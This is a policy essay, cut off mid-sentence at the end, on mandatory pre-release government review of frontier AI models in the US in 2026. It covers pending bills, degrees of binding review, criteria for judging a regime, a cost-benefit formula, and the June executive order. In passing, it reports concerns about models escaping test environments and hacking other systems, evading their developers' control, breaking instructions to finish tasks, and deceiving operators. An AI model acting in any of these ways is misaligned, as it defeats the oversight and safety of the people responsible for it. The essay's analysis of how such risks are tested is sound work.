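# Judging the First Mandatory Pre-Release Reviews of Frontier AI Models

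## What mandatory review before release means

Mandatory pre-release review is a form of AI regulation in which someone other than the developer examines a highly capable model before the public can use it, and the developer cannot realistically refuse. Medicines and passenger aircraft have needed official approval before sale for decades. Until 2026, each AI developer in the United States chose its own tests, judged the results and picked the release date without needing such approval.

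US policy on AI changed quickly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report, traces how the Trump administration worked to remove rules it saw as obstacles to innovation, from its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to its recommendations to Congress in March 2026. Around the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. Within days, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, which Axios describes in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, each of which would let the government block a dangerous model. They also described approval before release as, in effect, what the administration already practices.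 The European Union and China have binding rules for AI models in force.

### What reviewers look at

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Lawmakers need a more exact definition and usually base it on the computing power used in training. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips would need about four months. Computing power is only a proxy for danger, but it is appealing because a developer knows the figure in advance, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

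To find that out, developers and outside testers run structured tests called evaluations. Some measure ability, such as whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in real software or correct a novice's mistakes in a laboratory procedure. Others examine conduct, such as whether the model stays within its instructions when breaking them would finish the job sooner. A third kind tests safeguards, the measures meant to prevent people from misusing a dangerous ability. These include refusals trained into the model, filters that scan inputs and outputs, and limits on who gets access. A model with dangerous abilities may still be acceptable to release if its safeguards work, so testing only the bare model or only the finished product gives a reviewer incomplete evidence.

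Most of these laws aim at catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act defines this as a foreseeable, material risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of three ways. The model might give help, not otherwise publicly available, with a cyberweapon or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. Because the harm must occur in a single incident, a chatbot that contributed to one death in each of a thousand separate cases would fall outside the definition.

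### Why check before release

The simplest argument for review before release applies to models whose weights are published, as some developers choose to do. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Once they are published, anyone can download, copy and run the model, and deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies. Most of the safeguards are also lost, because the filters stay on the developer's servers and anyone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. If a government discovers a danger after publication, it can prepare the world for the model but can no longer withdraw or fix it.

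The developers of many of the strongest models keep the weights and sell access over the internet, which they can cut off within hours. For these models, the argument for review before release has to rest on harms that cutting off access can't undo. A pathogen keeps spreading after the developer closes the account of the person who made it, and closing an attacker's account doesn't undo the week a hospital spent without its systems. Review before release adds little when a developer can easily correct a mistake afterward, such as a model's clumsy legal summaries. So the argument supports checking for a short list of severe and irreversible harms, but not for everything a model might do badly.

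Mandatory review before release also has drawbacks. Testers can't observe how millions of users will combine a model with tools and purposes that no tester thought of. A delay also postpones the model's benefits along with its risks, including its use in finding and repairing software flaws before attackers find them. The case for review still holds for weight releases and pathogen risks, but both drawbacks count against a long list of triggers and a slow queue.

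### Mandatory, before release, review

Each part of the phrase "mandatory review before release" can refer to several different arrangements, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

Whether a review is mandatory depends on what happens to a developer that refuses it. A statute penalizes refusal: the July FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo outside assessment, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Under a procurement condition, the government buys only from developers that accept review, and a developer can refuse by giving up those sales. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on bringing commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work at nearly $200 million. A company enters the FRONTIER Act's top tier only if it has spent at least $10 billion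 on AI development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If one such company had received all of the Pentagon's spending, the money would have covered about 6% of that yearly amount. Losing the sales alone would not make a large developer accept review, although losing standing in Washington might.

Government pressure can bind a developer more tightly than a statute, and it is harder to recognize. The framework under the June executive order is voluntary on its face, yet Hashim and colleagues liken the administration's practice to a licensing regime. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A developer that needs export permissions, contracts and goodwill from the same government has little room to refuse. It makes sense to call a review mandatory if the developer cannot refuse it,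 either by law or in practice, because the developer behaves the same way in both cases. Under pressure alone, however, the developer may lack the published criteria and the right to appeal in court that come with a statute.

Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, gave another reason for a statute in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wrote that one of the most promising ideas was to place truly independent monitors inside AI companies, but that requiring this of all of them would take legislation. A voluntary scheme leaves out developers that would rather not take part, and those may well be the ones that most need watching.

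"Before release" can also mean several things. Release means making a model available to people outside the developer, which many texts call external deployment. Before that comes internal deployment, when the developer uses the model for real work in-house, such as writing the code for its successor, and before that comes training. A review could take place before any of these stages, and the word "pre-deployment" doesn't specify which. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from the House members Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also apply during development, letting CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, order companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow.

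Rep. Sara Jacobs has given a reason for starting so early. In a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." A model can do that before anyone has decided to release it, so a check at release would come too late. Theft of the weights also puts a model into other people's hands with no release decision for a reviewer to examine.

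"Review" is the word that people stretch furthest. The July FRONTIER Act is useful here because it contains three duties that the word could loosely cover:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments. The developer writes this itself.
- Large developers must undergo an independent compliance audit once a year. The auditor checks whether the company did what its own published safety framework promised.
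- The very largest must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses. The IVO judges whether the company's precautions are good enough, and it can see unredacted records at any time.

Only the IVO's work counts as review in the sense used here, which means an outsider examines the model itself and judges whether the precautions are adequate. A company could pass the annual audit by strictly following a weak framework, as long as the framework met any minimum the regulator had set. The audit also isn't timed to model releases, so a developer that passed in January might release two new models before the next one.

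### A ladder of bindingness

Regimes that have an outsider examine the model differ in how much the outsider's opinion counts. Four levels cover most of the range.

Notice is the lowest rung of the ladder. The developer must tell the government something, but the government need not act on it. For example, a House bill of June 25, 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Notice involves no examination, so strictly it is a precondition of review, but the ladder includes it because a government cannot test a model it does not know about.

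The next level of review is compulsory evaluation without a veto. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing program before deployment, but a bad result would not in itself keep a model off the market. The bill's text at congress.wiki also calls for a plan that uses the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. In effect, the sponsors proposed to require testing first and decide later whether to go further.

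On the third rung, the authority can also stop, suspend or restrict a release. The SAFE AI Act draft fits best here. Its evaluators would test the model against government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that looked unacceptably dangerous. A draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October, would also let the government block a release, but only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That requirement would make the power much harder to use than the one in the SAFE AI Act draft. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes in response to safety advocates' anger over the leak.

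The strictest form of mandatory review is licensing, which makes release unlawful until an authority approves it. Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clear example, since it requires approval before an advanced model can be released.

| Rung | If the reviewer objects | If the reviewer has not finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | No reviewer; the developer decides | No reviewer; the developer decides |
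| Compulsory evaluation, no veto | The developer may release anyway | The developer waits only if the law sets a waiting period |
| Evaluation plus blocking power | The authority can stop the release | Release goes ahead unless the authority acts |
| Licensing | Release stays unlawful | Release stays unlawful |

The top two rungs, blocking power and licensing, differ in the last column. They have much the same effect when a reviewer has reached a firm view. The difference matters when the reviewer is slow, short of staff or unsure, which may be most of the time for a new agency facing a new kind of model. In those cases, the developer can release the model by default under blocking power but must wait under licensing. A single clause can reverse this. If the law treats a license as granted after 30 days of official silence, licensing works like blocking power with a waiting period. Blocking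 power works like licensing if the developer must hold the model back until testing ends and the law sets no deadline for the tests. Anyone trying to identify a bill's rung should check the deadline and what happens if the reviewer misses it before considering what the sponsors call the bill.

A law on a lower rung can also be stricter than one on a higher rung. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three current bills, even though only MONITOR has full licensing. They base this on factors the ladder leaves out: who does the testing (government staff under SAFE, IVOs under MONITOR), whether the government sets the safety standards, and how early in a model's life the rules apply. Their judgment seems right, because a license from an undemanding examiner could protect people less than a veto held by a good one.

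A law that obliges a developer to publish a safety report on the day it releases a model imposes a mandatory duty, but one that falls below the bottom rung of the ladder. The July FRONTIER Act allows this timing, since it asks for the transparency report "before or when deploying." The developer writes the report and may publish it at the same moment as the model, so no outsider gets to examine anything first. If the developer had to send the same report to an agency a month earlier, the duty would count as notice. If the agency also had to run its own tests in that month, the duty would reach the second rung.

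Requiring developers to publish risk assessments changes what they do. A company that must publish an assessment has a reason to carry one out, and rivals and researchers will scrutinize it. Lawmakers in several states have relied on this effect. But publication works by embarrassing a company after release, which is little help when a model's weights are already on thousands of computers.

The July FRONTIER Act as a whole is harder to place than its reporting duty. The IVO has continuing access and must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. An IVO that spots a risk early might well trigger a suspension before release, but the sponsors' summary does not require developers to wait for the IVO's review before releasing a model. If the developer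 sells access over the internet, an order issued a week after release still shuts the model off. If it has published the weights, the order binds the developer but does not stop other people from running their copies. The bill's blocking power therefore fits the third rung, but its timing does not fit the ladder at all because release can come before review.

### Regimes and bills in December 2026

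Within six months, proposals in Congress have moved toward the top of the ladder. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have established CAISI in law to develop voluntary guidelines and standards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act followed on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined it. The outline of the SAFE AI Act came out the same day, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

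None of this is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted less ambitious laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

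| Regime or bill | Date | Status in December 2026 | Rung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive reviews | From June 2026 | Operating without a dedicated statute | Voluntary in form, close to licensing in practice |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | In force | Notice; evaluation and blocking power, mainly after release |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | In force | Close to licensing, for services offered to the public |
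| State laws: California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 | Enacted | Below the ladder |
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | 2025 | Introduced in the Senate | Compulsory evaluation, no veto |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | June 4, 2026 | Discussion draft | Below the ladder as to CAISI's voluntary standards |
| House bill on reporting dangerous capabilities | June 25, 2026 | Introduced in the House | Notice |
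| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte, Trahan and four others) | July 23, 2026 | Referred to committee; Trahan has since revised it | Blocking power, with no check tied to release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked October 2026 | Not introduced; company promised revisions | Blocking power, through a court |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | November 19, 2026 | Summary published | Blocking power |
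| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Outline November 19, draft early December 2026 | Discussion draft | Blocking power |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | December 3, 2026 | Newly announced in the Senate | Licensing |

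## Criteria for judging a first regime

A regime's rung on the ladder shows how much force a reviewer's opinion carries, but a forceful regime can still be a bad one. Reviewers with a veto might test for the wrong dangers, be lenient with a favored company, or take so long that the delay does more harm than the review does good. Judging a regime requires several criteria and evidence for each, and legal text supplies only part of that evidence. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compared seven countries and the European Union by scoring official documents. They note that their scores cover what a policy provides on paper and do not estimate enforcement or results.

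### Nine criteria and the evidence for them

Risk reduction matters most, and the clearest evidence of it is a release that changed because of a review. The developer might have postponed the model, added a filter, limited access to a few customers or dropped the release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a set of governance indicators, includes records of intervention as well as legal arrangements for suspending a model. The number of blocked models is easy to misread, because zero could mean that reviewers approve everything or that developers fix their models before submitting them.

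Dated records would help to tell these apart. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some regulatory frameworks already require companies to explain in their model reports why they decided to deploy. Such an explanation is more useful when it can be compared with the company's earlier plan. With little extra work, a law could require the developer to file its intended safeguards and release terms when it first gives notice of a model, well before testing starts.

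Coverage means whether the law applies to the right models. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) distinguishes over-inclusive definitions, which include cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, from under-inclusive ones, which miss cases the law should cover. A serious incident involving a model that the law didn't require anyone to submit for review is good evidence of under-inclusion. A year of reviews that find nothing dangerous is weaker evidence of over-inclusion, since dangerous models may be rare.

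People also disagree about which harms a review should cover. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want independent reviewers to look beyond catastrophic risk at how organizations use AI. They point out that the same model may need a check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. That is a good reason to examine hiring systems, but it applies less well to pre-release review, because most of a model's uses don't exist yet.

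A test is valid if its results predict what the model does outside the laboratory. The evidence for validity is therefore that a second team gets the same results and that later incidents are consistent with them.

Independence depends on who picks the reviewer, who pays, and who controls access and publication. Kalkar and colleagues find that outside evaluations typically happen because a company opted in or commissioned them, and that the company controls the terms either way. Getting the next assignment after publishing an unfavorable finding is better evidence of a reviewer's independence than a conflict-of-interest policy. The reviewer also needs independence from politicians, because government staff with no obligations to the developer may still answer to a White House that dislikes the developer.

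Predictability means that a developer can tell in advance what requirements its model must meet, and equal treatment means that similar models get similar decisions. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay on the administration's restrictions, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a broad release. A basic check would be whether the criteria were published before the decisions were made. A tougher check would be to give outside experts the test results without the companies' names and ask them to guess each decision. If they do no better than chance, the decisions depend on something other than the results.

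Due process gives a developer notice of the case against its model, a chance to answer, reasons for the decision and an appeal. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), US law forbids arbitrary or capricious licensing criteria. The agency must support its criteria with evidence, apply them consistently and have a reasonable basis for failing a model. Appeals that sometimes succeed are a sign that the process works, provided they are decided in time. A year-long appeal is nearly useless to a developer whose model will be out of date in six months.

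Legal limits also protect the public. Shapiro (2019) argues in *Law, Expertise and Rulemaking Legitimacy* that a company defends the public interest when it shows that an agency has exceeded its mandate, because doing so upholds the law that gave the agency its power. The people whom the law is meant to protect also need a way to complain when an agency does less than its mandate requires. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a grading scale for such accountability. Its top grade requires a flow of information, debate and judgment before an independent forum, with demonstrated enforcement. An arrangement that depends on companies' own reports receives the second-lowest grade, "strained."

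The costs of review include fees, staff time and postponed sales. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early argument for government oversight of these models, warned that rushed rules could burden safety research and strengthen incumbents. A $5 million review would take about 0.15% of the yearly AI spending of a company at the FRONTIER Act's top threshold, but 10% of the budget of a startup with $50 million to spend. Signs of harm to competition would include fewer new companies entering the market, or a cluster of models trained to just below the legal threshold.

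The easiest criterion to measure is speed, the time from a complete submission to a decision. The slowest tenth of cases is more informative than the average, because a developer planning a launch has to allow for a slow review.

The last criterion is whether the regime can learn and be revised. Such a regime would compare reviewers' predictions with what happened after release, publish the comparison and change its tests or thresholds as a result. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* expects agency rulemaking to lag behind technical progress, which is a reason to keep the details out of the statute. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly prefers several instruments that work together, such as evaluation standards and reporting duties, to one exhaustive law.

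### What the published lists include

Several groups have published criteria. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), an August memo from the think tank Third Way, lists eight attributes for a review regime: mandatory, comprehensive, continuous and iterative, tiered, flexible, transparent, pro-competitive, and "classified and unclassified," meaning that evaluators consult agencies holding secret information. Predictability and equal treatment are not among the eight, although Sexton writes that an approach without them "will fail." Sexton's main complaint about the present system is that it is unpredictable, and the chief example is the June order against Anthropic's model Fable 5.

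On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They want the government to set binding standards, independent auditors to examine models before both internal and external deployment, and Congress to leave states free to add stricter rules. The letter doesn't mention deadlines, appeals or cost, so a regime that took two years to review each model could meet all of its demands. The signatories call their list a minimum, so these omissions don't imply opposition. In its own principles, ARI asks for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to restrict or pause deployment.

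Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released six principles on October 7. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan in which NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, would write the safety standards, and developers could not release covered models until an independent audit confirmed that the models met those standards. The framework also covers children's safety, support for workers and international cooperation. Cantwell has left enforcement for later. A committee aide said it would be worked out in discussions over the bill and might include civil or criminal penalties, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

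*Understanding Regulation* (Baldwin, Cave and Lodge 2011) offers a more general test, which judges a regulator on its legislative mandate, accountability, due process, expertise and efficiency. Most of these concern how the regulator works, and only efficiency comes close to measuring what the public gets for its money. *Regulatory Excellence and Lucidity* (Baldwin 2015) explains that results alone would be enough if everyone agreed on which results the regulator should deliver, but mandates tend to be vague and contested, so the people affected demand a fair and open process for settling what the mandate means. A mandate based on whether a model is "too dangerous to release" is highly contestable. Under the general test, the US executive reviews also have a weakness that better testing of models can't fix. They have no dedicated statute, so nobody can hold them to a mandate that Congress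 wrote for the purpose.

| Criterion | Sexton's memo | Coalition letter | Cantwell's framework | Baldwin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk reduction | A model that fails stays off the market | Binding, enforceable standards | No release before an audit | Mandate |
| Coverage | Any lab releasing frontier models in the US | Advanced models, in internal and external use | Catastrophic risks, with special standards for open models | Mandate |
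| Validity of tests | Holistic evaluation, including classified evidence | Substantive evaluation | Measurable standards | Expertise |
| Independence | Independent evaluation | Mandatory independent audits | Government and independent experts | Accountability, in part |
| Predictability, equal treatment | Argued for, but not among the eight attributes | Government-set standards | Clear standards | Due process |
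| Due process | Time-bound, reversible decisions | Absent | Enforcement left open | Due process |
| Cost, competition, speed | No burden that deters responsible rivals | Absent | Proportionate requirements | Efficiency |
| Ability to learn | Continuous, iterative oversight | States may go further | Regular updates to standards | No separate test |

### Where the criteria conflict

No regime can do well on everything in the table, because some of the criteria conflict. The hardest conflict is over secrecy. Sexton wants evaluations to be as transparent as practicable and also wants them to draw on classified information. A full account of how testers got a model to help design a pathogen would amount to instructions, but if evaluators report only that the model failed, nobody can check whether the decision was fair. US law could lead to more secrecy, since agencies may skip public notice and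 comment for rules on military or foreign affairs functions, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* foresees AI approval rules that concern those functions.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish the standard, the dates, the outcome and the general type of danger, and to withhold the method. The developer would still need to see the evidence to contest it. No developer can see a rival's file, so a judge or inspector with security clearance would have to compare the files to check that developers are treated equally.

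Improving the tests can also make them less independent. Cantwell's aide suggested that national security experts should test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, and that outside groups might be better suited to testing whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division would probably improve the results, but it would leave the subjects that outsiders are least able to check to the government's own staff, who are less independent of the White House than other testers.

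Sexton's proposal for tiered release creates a tradeoff between safety and competition. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get a new model first, giving them time to fix their systems before attackers have it. But someone would have to decide which defenders to trust, and the companies chosen would get a head start over those left out.

Revising the rules frequently also has drawbacks. As Baldwin notes, people want regulators to respond to change but also want enough stability to plan their investments. A developer that commits billions to a training run needs to know roughly what standard the finished model will face. Regulators could limit the disruption by updating the tests freely, since they become outdated quickly, and changing the level of risk that counts as unacceptable only with notice.

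Even compatible demands may have to come in a certain order. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that a proposed federal framework presents its obligations as a list, but they form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Cantwell's audit rule has the same problem. Auditors can't confirm that a model meets NIST's standards until NIST has written them, so a law that took effect earlier would either halt every covered release or produce audits with no standards to apply. A first law therefore needs interim standards, even if they are rough.

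### An illustrative calculation

Since the criteria conflict, someone has to weigh them, and a simple formula shows what the weighing involves:

Net benefit per release = p·s·a·L − (1−p)·f·D − C

Every value in the table below is illustrative. None is an estimate of the real risk.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 2% |
| s | Chance that review detects the danger | 60% |
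| a | Chance that detection changes the release enough to prevent the harm | 50% |
| L | Expected harm if a dangerous model goes out unchanged | $10 billion |
| f | Chance that review delays a safe model | 5% |
| D | Cost of that delay | $200 million |
| C | Cost of the review | $5 million |

The first term, the harm that review prevents, is 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $60 million. Delays to safe models cost 0.98 × 0.05 × $200 million, or $9.8 million. Subtracting the cost of delays and the $5 million for the review itself leaves a net benefit of about $45 million per release.

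If detection never changes a release, a is zero and the formula gives a loss of $14.8 million. That figure assumes that false alarms still delay safe models. If developers ignored all warnings, the loss would be the $5 million spent on the review. With the other values fixed, review breaks even when a is about 12%, so a regime can be worthwhile even if it often fails to act on what it detects, but not if it always defers to developers. Changing only L, review breaks even at about $2.5 billion. For a harm of $1 billion, the July FRONTIER Act's minimum for property damage, review would lose about $9 million per release. On these numbers, reviewing every frontier model is justified only if the harms it could prevent are well above that legal minimum.

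Reviewers can give a false clearance to a model that is too dangerous to release, or raise a false alarm about a safe one. Suppose they review 1,000 models, 20 of which are dangerous. They detect 12 of the 20, and the authority or the developer acts effectively on six. The other 14 are released, eight because of false clearances and six despite correct warnings. Reviewers also delay 49 of the 980 safe models because of false alarms.

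That makes 61 alarms, of which 49 are false. Loosening the tests in response would usually be a mistake, though a Commerce Secretary who looked only at this record might well ask for it. Detecting one more dangerous model is worth $5 billion on average, given the even chance that anyone acts on the warning, and a false alarm costs $200 million. Looser tests would therefore be worthwhile only if they removed more than 25 false alarms for each additional false clearance. Political pressure may still favor looser tests, because a developer complains as soon as its product is delayed, whereas the public learns of a false clearance only after something has gone wrong.

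The cost of each review also limits speed. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and asks Congress for at least $100 million a year. If the government paid the full $5 million for each review, the present budget would cover three reviews a year and nothing else, and the larger one would cover twenty.

### Choosing a baseline

The $45 million figure is relative to having no review at all. People who argue over a first law often compare it with something else, which causes some of their disagreement.

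Comparing a law with an ideal one is useful while the text can still change, because it shows drafters what to fix and keeps them from being satisfied with a weak bill. Anyone who thinks a weak law would block a better one later has a further reason to hold out for the ideal. But the comparison is a poor guide to a final vote, because every first law falls short of the ideal and legislators can't vote for the ideal law instead.

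Comparing a regime with having no law requires supporters to show that there is a problem and that a rule would reduce it. The Mercatus Center's *Ten Principles for Better Regulation* takes this approach and cites Executive Order 12866, which tells federal agencies to identify the problem they intend to address and assess its significance. This is a useful discipline, particularly when the worst harms are still forecasts. Its weakness here is that some rules already exist. CSIS finds incident-reporting duties in many existing frameworks, including New York's 72-hour deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House also finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities.

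The right baseline for a vote on a bill is what would happen without it, since that is what legislators get if they reject the bill. Sexton uses this baseline when arguing that the government already has a standing veto over releases and that almost any predictable, mandatory process would improve on the current volatility. But the baseline is a forecast, and each side can choose a convenient one. Using this baseline can also reward bad behavior, because an erratic administration makes any statute look good by comparison.

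Pre-emption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one, is a good example of competing forecasts. The coalition expects strong state laws, so its signatories count losing those laws as a drawback of a weaker federal standard. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a libertarian Cato Institute commentary on Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) expects a costly and confusing patchwork and concludes that a federal law must replace it. Both use the same baseline but disagree about what the states will do.

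The table below compares the first law in the worked example, worth $45 million per release, with five alternatives. The values are again illustrative, and p, L and D are unchanged.

| Alternative | Assumptions | Value per release | First law's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal law | s = 90%, a = 90%, f = 2%, C = $20 million | $138 million | −$93 million |
| No review | None | $0 | +$45 million |
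| Voluntary testing | s = 50%, a = 20%, f = 0, C = $5 million | $15 million | +$30 million |
| Executive review continues | s = 50%, a = 90%, f = 15%, C = $5 million | $56 million | −$10 million |
| Executive review has an even chance of lapsing, with nothing after it | As above, half the time | $28 million | +$17 million |

In the last two rows, an executive that can stop almost any release may prevent more harm than a cautious statute, even with three times as many false alarms. That advantage lasts only while the practice continues, and a new president or a change of mood could end it. Much of a statute's value may be that it would remain in force after such a change. On these numbers, the two options are equal if executive review has about an 81% chance of continuing, so choosing between them requires a political judgment about that chance, which testing models can't provide.

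### Effects outside the formula

Developers may behave differently because they expect a review. If they improved their safeguards and cut the chance of a dangerous model from 2% to 1.5%, the net benefit would rise from $45 million to about $80 million. Reviewers would then find nine dangerous models per thousand releases instead of twelve, and critics could cite the lower count as proof that the regime did nothing. Reviews could also increase the risk if developers and customers treated official clearance as a reason to stop looking for problems.

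The formula counts the cost of delay only for false alarms, but a compulsory waiting period delays every safe model. If the $200 million represents a four-month delay, a one-month wait costs $50 million at the same rate, enough to cancel the net benefit. This is a strong reason to test while the developer is still finishing the model, so that the review adds little delay.

Stopping one model prevents less harm if another company, perhaps abroad, releases an equally dangerous one three months later. The delay may still be valuable if defenders use it to patch software or prepare medical countermeasures. If a rival is that close behind, L should be the harm that the delay prevents, which may be much smaller than the harm the model could do.

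The largest difficulty is that nobody knows p or L to within a factor of ten. Review loses $12 million per release if p is 0.1% and gains $286 million if p is 10%. L is also an average, so an L of $10 billion could mean that every dangerous model does $10 billion of damage, or that one in a hundred does $1 trillion and the rest do none. These cases call for different levels of caution, but the formula gives the same result for both.

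Experience will narrow the range slowly. If 2% of frontier models were dangerous, there would still be a 36% chance that a run of fifty contained none, so a few years without a dangerous model would prove little. Reviewers can learn faster from near misses, such as a safeguard that failed in testing or a model that almost completed a dangerous task. The formula leaves out the value of that information, although it could improve every later review. A first regime that collected such cases and shared them with other testers might be worth having even if its early reviews cost more than the harm they prevented.

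## The US executive reviews of 2026

The US reviews of 2026 are hard to classify as mandatory or voluntary. Participation is formally voluntary, but within four weeks of the order that set up the scheme, Anthropic had taken its best model offline worldwide to comply with a government directive, and OpenAI had scaled back a launch at officials' request.

The reviews followed a jump in AI models' hacking ability. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the general public. The White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was soon preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the strongest models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI,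 according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### The June order

President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. A briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), attributes the rejection to concerns from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Much of the argument was about how long the government would have with a new model. An earlier version gave it 90 days, and Sacks stopped objecting once the figure fell to 30, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Trump signed the 30-day version, Executive Order 14409, in private on June 2.

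The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." The developer of such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. After that, the model goes to "trusted partners," chosen jointly by the developer and the government, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

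The 30 days come before release to the partners, though people often describe them as a review before public release. Just Security's legal analysis *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the government hasn't finished testing by day 30, or has finished and still objects. Models qualify based only on their hacking ability, so one that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not be covered.

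Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls what the administration did next a stark contradiction of this clause. That is fair as a political criticism, but the clause is legally narrower than it looks. It limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies hold under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not have sued the government for violating the disclaimer.

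The order cites no statute that could support a licensing scheme. But other statutes give agencies power over particular transactions, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a US government directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's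 account.

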